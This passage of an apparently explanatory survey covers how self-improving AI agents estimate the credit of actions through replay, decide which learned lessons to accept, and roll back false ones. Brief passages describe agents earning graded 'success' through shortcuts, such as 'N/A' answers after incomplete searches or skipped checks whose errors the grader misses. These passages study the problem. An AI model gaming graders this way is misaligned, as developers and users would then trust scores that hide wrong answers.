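Suppose the predicted credit is 0.30, the true credit is 0.10 and $q$ is 20%. In the 80% of cases without a replay, the estimate stays at 0.30. In the other 20%, it averages $0.30 + 5 \times (0.10 - 0.30) = -0.70$. The overall average is $0.8 \times 0.30 + 0.2 \times (-0.70) = 0.10$, which is the true credit. In general, $S$ averages $q$ whatever the replay would show, so

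$$E[\hat\Delta] = d + \frac{q}{q}\big(E[D] - d\big) = E[D] = \Delta$$

This is the doubly robust estimator again. The developer knows the propensity because the system chose it, so poor predictions do not bias the result. For this to hold, the system has to commit to each prediction before seeing the replay, log the exact probability it used and keep every replay it starts.

The system must also choose the alternative using only what was known before the original action. If the choice depends on that action, training can go wrong. In the extreme case where the alternative always matches the original action, every difference averages zero and the agent learns nothing, even if some actions are much better than others.

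The variance of a single estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{\sigma_D^2}{q} + \left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right)(d - \Delta)^2$$

where $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of the difference between branches. Better predictions shrink only the second term. In a check of 16,000 decisions, where the system replayed about 14% on average, the corrected credits had a standard deviation of about 1.4, although true credit can only range from −1 to 1. The most influential 1% of decisions accounted for 26% of the total weight in the update.

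Meng and colleagues first tested the method on 2,000 artificial decisions whose true effects they could calculate. The predictions alone had a typical error of 0.116. Correction reduced this to 0.067, but only when they averaged 256 repetitions of the replay procedure. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three sets of questions, repeating each method eight times. All methods could generate the same amount of text. The table shows the percentage of questions with both the right answer and complete evidence.

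| Training method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 51.8 | 31.0 | 50.4 |
| Replay used only to train the predictor | 52.5 | 33.0 | 50.4 |
| C3, which compares replayed alternatives directly | 55.8 | 35.9 | 52.4 |
| Calibrated replay | 56.7 | 36.8 | 52.2 |

Calibrated replay clearly outperformed training without replay on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. C3 came within a point of it on all three benchmarks without using the correction formula, so most of the gain seems to come from running the alternatives. In a stricter test, Meng and colleagues gave two versions of the training update the same replay records. After one update, the calibrated version scored 0.12 points higher on HotpotQA (interval −0.17 to 0.41) and 0.36 higher on MuSiQue (−0.09 to 0.79), so whether the correction helps in a single update remains uncertain.

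For the same number of original runs, calibrated replay took about twice as much computation as training without it. At the largest computing budget tested on MuSiQue, replaying actions with equal probability scored 39.5%, compared with 36.8% for the calibrated method's targeted choices. Wrong verifier labels were a more serious problem. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the labels, the calibrated method's score on MuSiQue fell to 30.2%, slightly below the score from training on clean labels without replay.

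### How much a few replays can resolve

In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang (2026) tested whether replay gives the same results when repeated, using 172 decisions from 43 runs in the ALFWorld household environment. At each decision, the agent replayed its original action 16 times and tried four alternatives 16 times each, continuing to the end of the task each time. Zhang then repeated the procedure with new random draws, for a total of 27,520 replays.

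The two sets of results agreed fairly well on the size of the effects (correlation 0.74) but much less well on their ranking (0.33). This can happen when a few decisions have large effects and many have small effects whose order changes by chance. When the first set used only one run per action instead of 16, both correlations fell to 0.24. The rankings agreed better among decisions from the same run, but many of those decisions were tied.

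Even with 16 runs per action, the 95% interval for a decision's effect excluded zero for only 3 of the 172 decisions. If the agent succeeds about half the time, the standard error for one decision's effect is about 14 percentage points. Reducing it to 2.5 points would take 500 runs per action, or 2,500 runs for a single decision.

A developer who wants a lesson's average effect can use the same 2,500 runs much more efficiently by restoring 1,250 different states and running each one once with the lesson and once without. The standard error would be about 2 points. This would show whether the lesson helps on average, but not which decisions it changed.

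Zhang also used replay to look for better actions in 30 failed runs. Zhang used a score to select which decision to revisit, then picked the alternative action that succeeded most often in a first set of replays. A second set tested that alternative, so that lucky results in the first set would not inflate its measured success rate. When the score was the model's confidence in its action, the chosen alternatives succeeded 8.5 points more often than repeating the original action (interval 0.6 to 20.6). But revisiting decisions selected by this score worked only 3.3 points better than revisiting randomly selected ones (interval −2.1 to 13.3). The experiment therefore supports using replay to find a better action, but not using the score to select which decision to revisit.

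Even the benefit of choosing actions by replay was unstable. In the original data, choosing by replay added 7.5 points (0.8 to 16.7) over taking the first alternative in a default order. In a later test on the same failures, with fresh runs and more decisions to choose from, it added only 0.8 points (−1.3 to 3.8).

### Changing the record instead of the action

Replay can also test how an agent uses its log. The ReplayLens method, introduced in *REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), keeps the same past actions and scores but changes how they are matched, named or ordered. It then rebuilds the agent's memory and has the agent face the same decision again.

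In the main test, GPT-6 Astra read 24 past results, then chose among four ways of selecting training data for a classifier. The table shows how often each change to the history altered its choice, after correcting for variation between repeated calls. In the example, option A scored 0.9 and option B scored 0.1.

| Change to the history | Example | Choices that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the scores | A now has 0.1 and B has 0.9 | 81% |
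| Reorder whole records | B's record comes before A's | 0% |
| Rename the options everywhere | A and B become X and Y | 0% |
| Move the names but leave the scores in place | B's name is now beside 0.9 | 77% |

On these histories, GPT-6 Astra always picked the option with the highest average recorded score, even after the researchers swapped the scores, so its choices depended on which score belonged to which option. That average is the option's success rate when tried, so confounded or wrongly graded results would mislead an agent that follows this rule.

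In another test, GPT-6 Astra started with eight past trials, ran three new experiments and submitted a final design. Swapping the scores of the past trials lowered its average score on 48 tasks from 0.618 to 0.359. The three new experiments did not fully make up for the false records, and random search with the same records did better, at 0.443. On 24 debugging tasks, swapped scores changed the agent's first choice of patch 60% of the time but its final choice only 17% of the time. Its average score on hidden tests fell from 1.000 to 0.875.

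The order in which events reach an agent's memory can also change its decisions. One memory design held 16 entries and dropped the oldest when full. Feeding it the same events in a different order left it with different entries and changed 57% of choices, although the average result barely fell. Three other designs kept the same text whatever the order. A developer moving an agent's memory to a new system could use this test to check that the move does not change the agent's decisions.

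These experiments show how the record affects the agent's next choice. They don't show whether A caused its score of 0.9, and Xu and colleagues state that their method does not estimate how well a policy performs.

### Changing websites, irreversible actions and model updates

Restoring a state works best when the developer controls everything the agent can interact with. Meng and colleagues' agent searched a fixed local collection of passages, and about 40,000 checks of restored states found no mismatches. An agent that uses a live website may find different prices or search results when it returns. Running both branches at the same time makes the comparison fairer, but it measures the decision's effect only under the website's current conditions. The branches can also interfere with each other, for instance if one books the last seat.

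Replaying a run on the live service would repeat actions that cannot be undone, such as sending an email or making a payment. Meng and colleagues recommend using an isolated copy of the service instead, or an emulator that behaves the same way every time. A simulated payment system can show whether the agent sends the right amount, but a simulated customer may not react as a real one would.

A model update can distort a replay, just as it distorts a comparison of last month's runs with this month's. The developer has to run both branches on the same model version, but a provider that hosts the model may update it between the two runs.

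Small changes can add up over a long task. Meng and colleagues prove that if an update changes the probability of any action by at most 1 percentage point at each step, an action's credit could shift by as much as 20 points over ten remaining steps. The shifts they measured during training were much smaller, averaging 1 point after one update and 4 points after eight. They therefore measure credit again after every update.

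## Accepting, rejecting and undoing learned changes

Once a developer has estimated a lesson's effect, a person or an automated process must decide whether the agent keeps the lesson. Accepting a lesson that brings no real improvement is called a false promotion. How often this happens depends on how accurate the test is and what share of the proposed lessons are useful.

### How many accepted lessons are false

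Suppose an agent proposes 100 lessons, of which 10 help and 90 do nothing. A test with 80% power accepts eight of the helpful lessons on average. With a 5% false-positive rate, it also accepts 4.5 of the useless ones. About 36% of the accepted lessons are then false, although the test is wrong about only 5% of useless lessons. If $h$ is the share of proposed lessons that help, $w$ the power and $\alpha$ the false-positive rate, then

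$$\text{share of promotions that are false} = \frac{\alpha(1-h)}{\alpha(1-h) + w\,h}$$

The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Useful lessons accepted | Useless lessons accepted | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 4.5 | 36% |
| Only 2 of the 100 lessons help | 1.6 | 4.9 | 75% |
| The test has only 100 tasks with the lesson and 100 without | 1.8 | 4.5 | 71% |
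| The false-positive rate is 1%, with the same number of tasks | 5.6 | 0.9 | 14% |
| A lesson must pass twice, on new tasks each time | 6.4 | 0.2 | 3% |
| The agent keeps any lesson after one successful run | 7.0 | 54.0 | 89% |

The assumed effect of a helpful lesson is a rise in success from 60% to 65% in the small test and from 60% to 70% in the last row, which shows success copying. One successful run is such weak evidence about a lesson that the accepted lessons are hardly better than the proposed ones, 90% of which were useless.

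Running a second test takes little extra work because only 12 or 13 of the 100 lessons reach it. But it requires new tasks, and developers often have only one benchmark.

### Testing on the same benchmark again and again

Reusing a benchmark makes false promotions more likely. If an agent proposes several changes and keeps the one with the best score, that score is probably partly due to luck, and each new round adds another chance of error. Standard corrections for multiple testing handle both problems, but they assume that the changes were designed without using the benchmark's results. A self-improving agent bases each proposal on what scored well before, so its proposals come to fit the benchmark's particular tasks.

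Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, propose an acceptance method called REUSE that allows for this. The agent never sees its benchmark scores. After each round, it learns only which of its $K$ candidates the method promoted, if any. The benchmark can therefore influence later proposals only through the sequence of past decisions, and the possible sequences can be counted. Before round $t$, with $p$ promotions so far, there are

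$$\binom{t-1}{p} K^p$$

possible histories. With eight candidates per round, for example, there are 16 ways to have made one promotion before round 3. Each history determines the next candidates without any further look at the benchmark, so an ordinary statistical test of those candidates is valid. REUSE divides a total error budget $\alpha$ among all the comparisons that could occur under any history:

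$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}$$

These amounts sum to at most $\alpha$ over all rounds, histories and candidates. With $\alpha = 5\%$, there is at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the run is a real improvement.

The budget for one comparison shrinks extremely fast. With eight candidates per round, it starts at 0.16% and falls to about $1.3 \times 10^{-14}$ by round 50 if there have been three promotions. But the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect depends only on the logarithm of that budget:

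$$\Delta_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of benchmark tasks and $d$ is the share of tasks on which the old and new versions get different results. With 10,000 tasks and $d = 10\%$, the detectable gain rises from 1.2 percentage points in the first round to 2.6 in round 50. With 2,000 tasks, it rises from 2.7 points to 5.7.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on a program that predicts the type of forest cover. In each of 200 rounds, a small Qwen model proposed up to eight changes to the program. They ran each acceptance rule 30 times with a benchmark of 2,000 examples and 30 times with one of 10,000. To check whether each accepted change was a real improvement, they tested it on 50,000 examples that none of the rules had used.

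| Acceptance rule | Promotions per run (2,000 examples) | False share (2,000 examples) | Final gain in points (2,000 examples) | Final gain in points (10,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best score | 13.0 | 19% | 7.04 | 7.19 |
| Keep a population of top scorers | 14.3 | 21% | 6.72 | 6.85 |
| Ordinary test at the 5% level | 6.4 | 2% | 6.45 | 7.23 |
| 5% split equally over all possible tests | 1.3 | 0% | 2.35 | 6.90 |
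| REUSE | 3.2 | 0% | 7.02 | 7.19 |

An ordinary paired test removed most of the false promotions. Over both benchmark sizes, 7 of its approximately 435 promotions were false, compared with none of about 273 for REUSE. Splitting the error budget equally across rounds also prevented false promotions, but with 2,000 examples it blocked most of the real progress. REUSE gives more of the budget to early rounds, which may be one reason it did better.

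The false promotions also did little harm here. Keeping the best score produced a final gain as large as REUSE's, even though about a fifth of its promotions brought no improvement. A useless setting in a small program may have almost no effect, but a useless lesson takes up space in an agent's prompt and can shape later lessons.

The guarantee fails if the agent sees the benchmark in any other way. An agent that writes lessons from its runs on a set of tasks cannot use the same tasks to accept those lessons under REUSE, so the developer needs a separate set whose transcripts and scores never reach the agent. Sun and colleagues have tested the method only on this classification problem, and name coding agents as a next step.

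### Looking for tasks where the lesson does harm

A lesson can raise the average score and still be wrong for some of the tasks where the agent will use it. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, look for such cases before accepting a lesson. Their method, Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE), has the agent state when the lesson applies, what it should do differently, what effect to expect and how to check the result. FGSE then adds the lesson temporarily and compares the agent's scores with and without it on three kinds of task:

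- 8 tasks where the lesson should help, on which the average score must rise by at least 3 points.
- 16 tasks designed to expose a lesson that is too broad, such as cases that look similar but don't meet its conditions. At most 5% may fail.
- 16 tasks that the agent could already do, on which the average loss must be no more than 1 point.

If the lesson helps but fails on a recognisable group of tasks, FGSE narrows the lesson's conditions once and tests it again. Otherwise, FGSE rejects the lesson.

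In one run, FGSE accepted 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected another 101 that had passed the 3-point test for usefulness. Those 101 failed on 22.8% of the tasks designed to expose problems, compared with 1.3% for the accepted lessons. A developer who checked only whether lessons helped on the intended tasks would have accepted those 101 as well.

Tang and colleagues report that 3.6% of accepted updates were harmful. Removing the tasks designed to expose problems raised this rate to 10.6% and lowered success on WebArena from 39.8% to 37.4%. When a language model decided which updates to accept, in place of the tests, WebArena success was 36.7%. It isn't clear how typical the 3.6% is, because ten of 14 individual benchmarks had higher rates. The rates ranged from 1.9% on a set of school mathematics problems to 13.1% on LoCoMo's long conversations.

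The tests are also small. With 16 tasks and a 5% limit, one failure is enough to reject a lesson. A lesson that would fail on 10% of such tasks still has a 19% chance ($0.9^{16}$) of passing. Any drop in score counts as a failure, so chance variation can also make FGSE reject a good lesson.

### Many reports of one observation

Some systems accept a lesson because several runs or agents support it. This works only if the support is independent. If five agents read the same outdated note and repeat it, they provide one piece of evidence. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the number of independent reports that $n$ reports are worth when each pair has a correlation of $r$:

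$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Five reports with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

*When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) presents GovMem, a system that addresses this problem. It groups observations that share a source, prompt, tool or earlier event, so that they don't count as separate evidence. It then searches for counterevidence and checks the situations in which the claim should hold. Finally, it promotes the memory, rejects it or sends it to a person for review.

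The researchers tested several policies on 120 candidate memories from their own project, 67 of which human reviewers had judged safe to store.

| Policy | False share of promotions | Safe memories promoted automatically | Candidates sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote every repeated claim | 44.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Check the number of sources and the scope | 37.1% | 98.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 9.7% | 97.0% | 37.5% |
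| Review everything without independent support | 3.3% | 88.1% | 49.2% |
| GovMem | 3.2% | 44.8% | 69.2% |

GovMem has a low rate of false promotions, but it leaves most decisions to people. Of the 120 memories, it promoted 31, one of them wrongly, and left 83 for human review. A much simpler rule, which sends every memory without independent support to review, was about as safe, promoted nearly twice as many of the safe memories and needed fewer reviews. On the 35 candidates that Qi and colleagues had set aside for a final test, 11.1% of GovMem's promotions were false, with a 95% interval from 0 to 37.5%.

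Qi and colleagues also examined 133 candidates from public records of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. Two reviewers labelled every candidate and settled their disagreements, rejecting 114 and leaving 19 for further review. None was safe to accept automatically. Eleven of the 133 had passed an automatic check for evidence that the claim had been verified, but that evidence was mostly standard output from testing software, file listings or the agent's own account of its debugging. The researchers had chosen these candidates because they were risky or borderline, so the result does not mean that coding agents never produce useful memories.

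The labels also record only whether reviewers judged that the evidence supported a lesson and that storing it might mislead an agent. They don't measure whether the lesson improved agents' performance, and an accurate lesson may have no effect, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found with the lessons they checked by hand.

### When a lucky score becomes the new standard

Wrongly accepting a change can distort later decisions if the system compares new candidates with the accepted version. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes this problem in a system that improves the recommendations in a gaming-community app run by NetEase, a Chinese internet company. Agents propose changes to the recommendation model, write the code, and train and test the new version. If the version scores high enough, it becomes the starting point and standard of comparison for later experiments. The researchers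 call the resulting risk the "KEEP ratchet".

Suppose a model's true score stays at 0.7000 and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.001. The system accepts any change that beats the recorded score by at least 0.001. A useless change happens to score 0.7012, so the system accepts it and records that score. The next change must score at least 0.7022. Among 100 more useless changes, there is a 75% chance that at least one reaches it. The recorded score would then have risen from 0.7000 to 0.7012 to at least 0.7022, although the model had not improved.

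The inflated standard also blocks real improvements. A change that truly raises the score to 0.7010 has a 50% chance of acceptance at the start, but only a 12% chance after the first false promotion. Rerunning the current version alongside each candidate would avoid comparing a fresh score with an old lucky one.

AutoLR could raise its threshold according to how much repeated runs of the same model varied, but this option was off during the period Zhang and colleagues studied, so the size of this noise is unknown. They compared a threshold of 0.001 with the spread of results across different candidates. The middle half of those results spanned about 0.0013 in one part of the app and 0.0012 in the other. These ranges mix real differences between candidates with noise, so we can't tell from them how often a useless change would pass.

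The system completed 1,586 evaluations and accepted 3.8% of the candidates in one part of the app and 5.0% in the other. Zhang and colleagues do not estimate how many of these promotions were false. They recommend repeating a test before changing the standard, and leaving the standard unchanged when nobody has measured the noise. AutoLR could already set aside a promising version without making it the new standard. People decided which versions to try on users, so the most immediate harm from a false promotion was wasted experiments.

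### Rejecting everything, and trying again instead

Strict tests can also reject every update. *ETA* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenETA, a system in which a language model controls a robot by choosing one action at a time. To be accepted, an update to the agent's stored experience had to meet the system's safety rules and pass a separate review. It then had to repeat the original success and improve results on new tasks without causing harm. None of the updates passed every test.

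One kind of update was a playbook written from a successful run and used only on the same task. In 30 simulated runs, the agent succeeded once with its playbooks and four times without them. If the playbooks made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 35% of the time. Narrower updates changed what the agent did at one stage of a task. When the researchers replayed the original tasks in four pairs of runs, the agent failed every time, with and without the update.

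Those failures are weak evidence against the updates, because the agent could not repeat its original successes either. If a single replay determines whether an update is accepted, one that raises an unreliable agent's success rate to 40% will still be rejected 60% of the time. The tests kept weak updates out of the shared store, but may also have excluded useful ones.

Even a lesson that helps may not be the best use of the computation needed to learn it. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hippo* that a memory method should beat an agent that gets more attempts instead. On four WebArena sites, GPT-5.6 Sol without memory succeeded on 64.3% of attempts, but with eight attempts at each task, it solved 73.6% of the tasks at least once.

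Their own method, Hippo, makes eight attempts at each task, compares them and writes lessons for later tasks. With those lessons, attempts on the same four sites succeeded 71.8% of the time on average. A single attempt with Hippo's memory was therefore nearly as good as the best of eight without it. But picking the best of eight requires a way to recognise the successful attempt, and Hippo has already made eight attempts at every task it learns from. A fair comparison would give both approaches the same number of attempts and the same feedback.

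Hippo also treats a success as a problem if the agent reached it for the wrong reasons. When Song and colleagues replaced this judgment with plain success and failure labels, the success rate fell on all five WebArena sites, by 1.8% to 8.5%. Some of the official successes were answers such as "N/A" that the agent gave after an incomplete search, and with plain labels these became examples to copy.

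### Why deleting the lesson may not be enough

Some false promotions will pass any test that is practical to run, so developers also need a way to undo them. Rollback means returning the agent's lasting state to an earlier version after a change turns out to be wrong or harmful.

Suppose an agent accepts a lesson to skip a slow database check. Over the next month it reads the lesson on 200 tasks, stores 120 of those runs as successful examples and writes six new lessons from them. The developer then discovers that skipping the check produces wrong answers that the grader misses. If the developer deletes only the original lesson, the agent can still copy the shortcut from the 120 examples and may find it again in the six lessons. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this danger error reproduction. It is why Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of a belief when they tested the belief's effect.

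A fuller rollback would go as follows:

1. Save a version of the store before every change, along with the model, prompts and search settings in use at the time. Without these, there may be no exact state to return to.
2. Trace origins. Each lesson needs a list of the runs it came from, and each run needs a list of the lessons and examples that the agent saw. The exposure log supplies the second list.
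3. Remove the lesson and its descendants from use. The descendants are all the runs in which the agent saw the lesson, everything the agent wrote from those runs, the later runs in which it saw any of that material, and so on.
4. Mark the affected records instead of erasing them. They still show what happened when the agent had the lesson, but they don't show how it performs without it.
5. Re-estimate the effects of other lessons. The agent may have tested them while the false lesson was in its prompt, and lessons can work differently together. Any score that serves as a standard for new candidates also needs measuring again.
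6. Retest the repaired agent on new tasks, against the version that was in use before the rollback. A rollback is itself a change and can make the agent worse.

The descendants can spread through a store quickly. If 5% of the stored examples are affected and the agent reads six random examples per task, 26% of its new runs will include at least one affected example. Not all of these runs are bad, since the affected examples may not have influenced some of them, and others may contain useful work unrelated to the false lesson. The developer can therefore keep these runs out of the store, test them and put back the ones that help.

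Selective removal works less well when the playbook goes into every prompt, because every run and every lesson since the false lesson was added descends from it. The developer can either restore the playbook from before the change, which also discards any good lessons learned since, or test the later lessons again. If the developer already shows each lesson at random half the time, about half of the runs since the change didn't include the false lesson. Those runs can provide new estimates for the other lessons, although the agent may have written some of them under the false lesson's influence.

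Existing systems have some of these parts. OpenETA's procedure stores an update's origin, version and the information needed for a rollback, though the system has not yet promoted any updates. AutoLR's archive did not fully link the versions that passed its automatic tests to those that people later tried on users, so nobody could reliably trace an online result to a particular offline promotion.

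Tang and colleagues' FGSE keeps checking lessons after accepting them. It counts the times a lesson fails to meet its stated expectations, and once the count is too high, the agent can no longer retrieve that lesson. Turning this monitoring off lowered the AppWorld score from 78.8 to 77.2. But blocking retrieval of a lesson does not remove the examples and other lessons that came from it.

Hippo can delete an old lesson when a new one replaces it. On WebArena, the agent succeeded 72.9% of the time when it could delete lessons this way and 70.1% when it could only add them. When it could also repeatedly rewrite and merge existing lessons, success fell to 54.6%, below the 64.2% it achieved with no memory. In a longer series of coding tasks, the version that could delete lessons led the add-only version by 14 points on early tasks and 16 points on new ones after 400 tasks. These comparisons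 support deleting old lessons over keeping or constantly rewriting them. However, Hippo bases its deletions on a language model's judgment of which lessons overlap or conflict, not on a measured effect.

A simpler safeguard is to keep every version and use the one that performs best on separate tasks. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, did this with agents that revised robot-control programs after seeing them fail. The final program was the version with the highest validation score, so a better earlier version could still be chosen over a bad last revision. But each round had only five validation scenes, so one scene could decide which version was chosen.

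Their study also shows that an early choice can persist after the reason for it is gone. The agents tended to patch programs inherited from earlier stages of training and seldom reorganised them. Some of these programs depended on precise object positions that were no longer available. Telling an agent to stop relying on those positions would leave the structure built around them, whereas restoring an older program would remove both the reliance and the structure.

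Rolling back an agent's memory cannot undo some effects of a lesson. The agent may already have sent emails, changed a customer's records or passed the lesson to another agent. If a developer has used the affected runs to train a model, undoing the lesson means returning to an earlier copy of the weights or retraining without those runs.

### Few rollbacks can mean few errors or poor detection

The number of rollbacks is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of how often a system accepts false lessons. If a system has accepted $F$ false lessons and $U$ useful ones, the expected number of rollbacks is

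$$\text{rollbacks} = d\,F + m\,U$$

where $d$ is the chance of detecting and removing a false lesson and $m$ is the chance of removing a useful one by mistake. Consider two invented systems that each accept 100 lessons and never remove a useful one.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| False lessons accepted | 5 | 40 |
| Chance of detecting each one | 100% | 10% |
| Rollbacks | 5 | 4 |
| False lessons still in use | 0 | 36 |

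System B has fewer rollbacks because it misses most of its errors. A developer who judged the systems by their rollback rates would prefer it.

Rollbacks can also be mistakes. If a developer checks 50 useful lessons every week with a test that has a 5% false-alarm rate, the test will wrongly flag two or three of them each time. Developers have also had little time to find faults in recently promoted lessons, so the rollback rate for last month's promotions may look lower now than it will in a year.

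To estimate the false-promotion rate, a developer has to retest a random sample of accepted lessons, including those that seem to be working. In System B, retesting 25 lessons should find about 10 false ones, provided each test is large enough to measure the lesson's effect. Comparing those results with the rollback records would show what share of false lessons the system normally catches.

None of the studies above compares success copying with exposure-aware learning on both false promotions and rollbacks. Sun and colleagues come closest on false promotions, but they compare ways of accepting changes to a classifier, and REUSE has no separate step for undoing a promotion. Pham and colleagues scored the playbooks that resulted from their tests of Randomized Block Curation, but did not measure how many false lessons each method accepted or later removed.

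To compare the two methods directly, researchers could start many copies of an agent with the same store and the same kinds of task. Half would keep lessons from successful runs, and half would keep a lesson only after testing it by randomly showing it in some runs and withholding it in others. Both groups would get the same total number of runs, including test runs. At fixed intervals, the researchers would retest a random sample of accepted lessons on tasks that neither group had seen. They would record how many lessons were false, how many the agents had already removed, and how many useful ones the agents had removed by mistake.
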